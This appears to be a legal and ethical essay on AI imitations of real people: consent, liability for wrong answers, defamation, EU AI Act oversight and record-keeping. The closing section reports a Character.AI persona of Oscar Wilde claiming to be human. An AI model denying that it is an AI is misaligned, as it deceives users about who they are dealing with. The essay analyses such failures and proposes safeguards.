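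A builder can train only on messages sent by the person being imitated and remove names from them. This helps, but a reply such as "I'm so sorry about the biopsy" still reveals what it was answering, and anyone who knows both people can guess who received it. Asking every correspondent is impossible for someone with twenty years of email. Leaving out whole categories, such as health, money and anything about children, would be more practical, as would restricting an imitation made from private messages to the person's own use. A client of a simulated doctor or lawyer should be able to assume that the training data includes nothing from earlier clients' cases, because doctors and lawyers owe each client confidentiality and cannot waive it on the client's behalf.

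### Employees, patients and the dead

An employee may consent because she is afraid to refuse. For this reason, European regulators think employers can seldom rely on their workers' consent, although they may have other legal grounds for using the data. The pressure is worse with an imitation, because it could eventually do part of her job. At the least, she should be able to refuse without being thought disloyal, and the imitation should stop when she leaves unless she makes a new agreement. The second condition matters in cases like the one in Shandong, where staff question an avatar of a former colleague. American law may also help. Schneider thinks a company could face a claim over an internal training avatar that resembles a former employee, because several states define "trade" broadly enough to include such uses.

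A patient who can no longer make decisions can't consent to a model that predicts what he would want, so he would have to consent beforehand, much as people write instructions about their future care. He would need to say which messages the model may read, which decisions it may inform, and whether his family may overrule it. Because he can't withdraw his consent later, someone he trusts should have the power to switch the model off, including when there is evidence that illness has changed what he wants.

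Legal protection for the dead depends on where they lived and how long ago they died. The New York provisions in Angwin's suit protect only the living. Separate laws protect names and likenesses with commercial value for 40 years after death in New York and 70 in California, and New York extended its rules on digital replicas of dead performers in December 2025. The right passes to heirs or to whoever bought it. Their permission makes an imitation lawful, but it is weak evidence of what the person would have wanted, especially when heirs earn money from each subscription. A statement in the person's will would be much better evidence. Without one, an imitation made from published work, for readers who know it is an imitation, seems easier to justify than one made from private letters.

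### Imitating people who would refuse

A rule that every imitation needs consent would go too far. Kazinnik and Sinclair imitated the Federal Reserve's rate-setters, and Zhang and colleagues imitated Supreme Court justices so that lawyers without money could practice. Officials who hold that much power shouldn't be able to veto research into how they use it. A politician would certainly refuse consent to a critic who wanted to build an imitation of him from his speeches to show that they contradict one another. That is no reason to stop her, since parodists have always imitated people who hated it.

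Ordinary readers also have an interest in this question, since anyone can ask a chatbot to edit a draft as Casey Newton would. Newton concedes that the difference between this and Grammarly's Expert Review is "narrower than I'd like it to be". He thinks Grammarly's conduct is worse because the company picked the names, built a feature around them and charged for it. Banning the private request would come close to banning people from asking what someone else would think, which they have always done with teachers and dead philosophers.

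Rothman would allow writing in another person's style as long as nobody is confused about who wrote or endorsed it. This is a good test for parody and scholarship, where a clear label removes most of the harm. It works less well when the imitation does the person's job. A test based on confusion would allow a free, clearly labeled imitation of a working editor even if it were good enough for her clients to stop hiring her. Angwin's complaint about "an imposter version of my hard-earned expertise", as Defector quotes it, would still apply, except for her objection to the selling. Current imitations are too generic for this to happen often, but if they improve, a label will protect the editor's reputation without protecting her income.

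## Who answers for what an imitation says?

A label can show readers that an editor didn't write her imitation's advice, but it doesn't determine who is responsible if the advice does harm. *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four roles: the person imitated, the creator who builds the imitation, the operator who runs it, and anyone who interacts with it. One person can have several of these roles. The retail analyst Greg Buzek, for example, sells access to an imitation of himself, so he is both the person imitated and the operator. The developer of the base model is usually a fifth party, and may never have heard of the person imitated.

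### One wrong answer

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* gives the example of a tutoring company that requires its tutors to have imitations built from their emails. When a tutor is unavailable, the imitation answers clients immediately.

Suppose a student emails to ask whether she can still register for an admissions test. The imitation replies in the tutor's name that she has until the end of the month if she pays a late fee. That was true last year, when the tutor wrote the emails the answer is based on, but the test's organizers have since abolished late registration. The student misses the test and loses a $10,000 scholarship.

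The tutor knew the new rule but didn't know that anyone had asked about it. She could have prevented the mistake only if the company had shown her the answer or asked her to update the imitation. The software firm that built the imitation didn't know the rule, but it knew that imitations answer questions their records don't cover, and it could have made this one pass deadline questions to a person. The tutoring company knew that students ask about deadlines and that nobody had updated the imitation for a year. The base model's developer knew none of this. The student could have checked the organizers' website, but she thought she was reading an email from her tutor.

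The tutoring company looks most at fault, since it knew the most and could have prevented the mistake most cheaply.

### Companies and their chatbots

The student's most obvious claim is negligence, meaning that the company didn't take reasonable care and this lost her money. Jake Moffatt won a similar case against Air Canada. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It told him he could apply within 90 days of buying his ticket, even if he had already traveled. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

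In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

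The tribunal hears small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions don't bind other courts. But a higher court in Hamm, Germany, reached a similar result in May 2026. The defendant was Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two media personalities known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which neither is. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organization Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had trained it only on accurate material, and that people know AI makes mistakes.

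The court rejected all of this. Aesthetify had easily stopped the false answers after a complaint, by adding an instruction to the prompt and a filter for the German word for "specialist". It could have done so before launch, and it should have expected people to ask about the doctors' qualifications. It was also responsible for its contractor's work. As for users' distrust of AI, the court doubted that the company would have installed a chatbot its customers didn't believe. The case can still go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. (DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the doctors liable, but the defendant was their company.)

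Under a California law reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, anyone sued for harm from an AI they developed, modified or used can't argue in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that others share the blame. A jury might put 60% of the fault on the tutoring company, 30% on the software firm and 10% on the student for not checking, which would reduce the student's damages by 10%.

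It is less clear whether a careful operator would be liable. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but he had almost no evidence about how it had tested the chatbot, so the wrong answer was nearly enough by itself to make the airline liable. DLA Piper thinks courts may in effect be imposing strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, quoted in Simon Willison's *AI and Liability* (2026), would get close to that result by treating AI systems as "agents of the person or organization that deploys them". The student would then win if a human assistant would have been careless to give the same answer, even if the company had tested its software thoroughly. In The Guardian's *AI and Liability* (2026), Schneier and Sanders accept that this could make AI lawyers and doctors unprofitable.

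Flyingpenguin's blog post *Who is Liable for Flaws in an Op-Ed on AI Liability?* objects that customers sometimes deploy the agent themselves. This is a serious problem for Gwern's guardian angels. Someone who buys one because she no longer trusts herself to recognize scams would be liable for its mistakes, though she is least able to prevent them. In a case like that, the maker should bear more of the cost.

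### Defective products and false promises

Product liability law is one way to hold an imitation's maker responsible. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* explains that a plaintiff could argue that an AI agent's design was defective because it lacked guardrails, didn't require human approval for high-stakes actions, or hadn't been tested against foreseeable misuse. Courts would probably ask whether a safer design was feasible. One clearly was for the tutor's imitation, since the software firm could have made it refer questions about deadlines to a person.

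But courts have been reluctant to treat bad information as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a US appeals court held that product liability law didn't cover the ideas in the book. A plaintiff can reply that an imitation is software that answers one person's question, and that the defect is in how the maker designed it.

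The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier. According to the website Agent Liability, it brings AI systems under strict liability from December 9, 2026. It covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it could help a patient but not the student.

Consumer protection law covers misleading claims about a product, and authorities or consumer groups can often act before any customer proves a loss. The Hamm case was of this kind. In February 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. Sellers of imitations could face similar action if they advertise an accuracy figure without saying how well guessing the average answer would score.

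### Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers

Courts judge doctors by the standard of a competent doctor. Lawyers must also protect their clients' confidences and avoid conflicts of interest, and American investment advisers must put their clients' interests first. These duties depend on a professional relationship, and it isn't always clear whether talking to an imitation creates one. If a doctor offers her imitation to her own patients, the relationship already exists, and a court would probably treat the imitation as one of her tools. But someone who sells strangers subscriptions to an imitation of a famous doctor will probably describe it as education or entertainment.

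Disclaimers won't always protect professionals. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer can't limit liability for malpractice in advance unless the client has a separate lawyer for that agreement. The association also advised in 2024 that lawyers should check the output of generative AI to a degree that depends on the task, but an imitation that answers clients without the lawyer's review gets no check at all.

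An imitation of a doctor also has no license to practice, however accurate it is, because the doctor's license covers only the doctor. In May 2026, the Pennsylvania Department of State asked a court to stop Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, from what the department calls the unlawful practice of medicine (*Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity*, 2026). Private plaintiffs are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's medical advice, and one alleges that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). None of these allegations concerns an imitation of a real doctor.

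Even a plaintiff who wins may not be paid. By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### False statements about people, and in their names

An imitation can make false statements about somebody else. The closest cases involve ordinary chatbots and search engines. In May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop showing AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to subscription scams. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google's system had written them in its own words, some of the claims appeared in none of the linked sources, and the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue. The court also held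 that readers had no duty to check the links.

Vetrugno (2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*) sees a trend across several German courts, which have used different laws to reach similar conclusions. But the Munich order is preliminary, and Google plans to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

American defamation law makes it harder for public figures to win, because they must show that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. It isn't obvious how to apply this test to a model's output, so a plaintiff may have to show what the company knew, for example from earlier complaints. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his case over a Google chatbot's false accusations of sexual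 assault. The judge said the case depended on ordinary defamation law at this early stage.

An imitation can also damage the reputation of the person it imitates. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a made-up quotation can defame the person supposedly quoted if it materially changes the meaning of what they said. If an imitation of a pediatrician recommends a dangerous dose, parents may conclude that she is incompetent. Clearly labeling the advice as coming from an imitation would weaken her defamation claim, since a reasonable reader wouldn't think she had written it.

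But the label may not protect her reputation. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a more accurate imitation can do more damage, because when an imitation is convincing, people blame its mistakes on the person instead of the software. Angwin similarly feared that Grammarly's users would blame her for advice she never gave.

### Does consent make the person responsible?

The tutor agreed to be imitated, but only because her employer required it. She had no control over the imitation's answers and didn't see them, so it would be unfair to hold her liable. It would be fairer to hold Buzek liable, because he sells access to his imitation and can change it or switch it off. Consent matters less than what the person knew, what they could have prevented and what they told people about the imitation.

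A celebrity who licenses an imitation falls somewhere in between. Under the FTC's endorsement guidance, endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive. If a coach has seen tests showing that her imitation doesn't give the advice she would give, but tells her followers that it does, she should answer for that claim even if she didn't help build the imitation.

A coach has an incentive not to read her imitation's conversations, because she may learn about dangerous answers and become responsible for stopping them. A contract can reduce this problem by making the operator cover her legal costs for answers she didn't approve and by letting her suspend the imitation. If she then finds a dangerous answer and does nothing, she deserves some of the blame.

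### Attorney, ghostwriter or delegate?

McIlroy-Young and colleagues compare imitations to legal stand-ins, such as an agent acting under a power of attorney. The agent can sign contracts that bind the person who appointed them, within the limits of the document, but also owes duties of loyalty and care and can be sued for breaching them. An imitation can't owe duties or pay damages, so the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. An imitation's agreements can still bind a person if she led others to believe it could speak for her.

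An imitation seems closer to a ghostwriter, since both produce words under someone else's name. The named author is responsible for a ghostwritten book because she can read and approve it before publication. The comparison would fit if the tutor had approved each email before the company sent it, but then the imitation would have saved her only the time spent typing.

Someone who runs an imitation of herself doesn't see every decision it makes, just as a manager doesn't see every decision she delegates to an employee. The manager is responsible for choosing a competent employee, giving clear instructions and supervising the work, and this is a reasonable standard for the person running the imitation too. But an employee makes decisions openly in his own name, can refuse an instruction and may lose his job over a bad decision, while an imitation presents its decisions as the person's own and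 faces no consequences for bad ones.

### An imitation's approval is not the person's

Suppose a bank uses one AI system to score loan applications and an imitation of its senior credit officer to approve the results. When the officer herself approves a loan, she has looked at it, can explain the decision later and has put her reputation behind it. The imitation's approval is only a prediction that she would approve. Even if its predictions were always right, she wouldn't be responsible for a loan she never saw, just as correctly predicting that someone would sign a contract doesn't bind them to it.

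A defender could reply that people often commit themselves in advance, as when they set up automatic payments. The officer could agree to let the imitation approve any loan under €5,000. She and the bank would then be responsible for adopting that rule, for its limit and for the testing behind it. But the bank's files should record that the imitation approved the loan under her rule, not that she did.

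The EU AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay aware of the danger of relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to "natural persons" (human beings) with the necessary competence, training and authority. An imitation therefore can't be the bank's designated overseer, however well it predicts the officer's decisions.

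However, the Act doesn't generally require a human to approve each decision. (It does require two people to confirm matches from some systems that identify people remotely by face or other physical features.) The bank could use the imitation to review loans if a human overseer could still monitor and override the whole arrangement. One person could then be responsible for thousands of approvals a day, which might satisfy the wording of the Act but would hardly be effective oversight. Checking a random sample of the approvals would help her notice problems.

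These duties don't apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by EU safety law. But the GDPR already restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and adding an imitation's approval doesn't make a decision less automated. The AI Act also does little for people who have already been harmed. The Munich court held that the Act gave the publishers only a way to complain to regulators, so they had to rely on ordinary German law.

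### Records that make responsibility traceable

Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had told him because he had taken a screenshot. A model may give a different answer when someone asks the same question again, so an operator without records may be unable to find out what its imitation said, or why. Thin audit trails also make it harder for insurers to price cover for AI agents, according to Li, an actuary, in *The new liability surface of AI agents*.

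McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest model cards, short documents that describe how a model was built and tested. These would help, but a dispute usually concerns one answer, so each answer needs a record of its own. For the tutor's imitation, it might look like this:

| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | AI imitation of the tutor, who has not read this answer |
| Version | Base model, persona and settings in use that day |
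| Sources | Two of the tutor's emails from last year |
| Last check against the tutor | Eleven months ago; she rejected 6 of 100 answers |
| Route to the tutor | A button that sends her the question |

The label should be part of the page or email, because the imitation can't be relied on to identify itself. Phillips, writing in *The Ticker Tape*, asked an imitation of Oscar Wilde on Character.AI in November 2026 whether it was human. It replied, "I am quite human, I assure you".

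An answer's sources are easy to record if the imitation uses retrieval, but after fine-tuning nobody can reliably tell which email produced the answer. That is another reason to use retrieval for facts such as deadlines.

Operators also have to decide how long to keep the records. Article 26 of the AI Act will require organizations to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, but Moffatt's case took fifteen months from the chat to the decision. Keeping full conversations for years creates privacy risks. Character.AI holds private conversations about users' mental health, and the attorneys general want those conversations protected in any sale of the company. An operator could give users a copy of each conversation, delete its own copy once the time limit for legal claims has passed, and keep only the version history and test results for longer.

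If the person imitated has died, the route should lead to someone else who is qualified and has agreed to answer. The tutor, however, was alive and knew the new rule. If the student had been able to send her the question, she could have saved the scholarship with a one-sentence reply.
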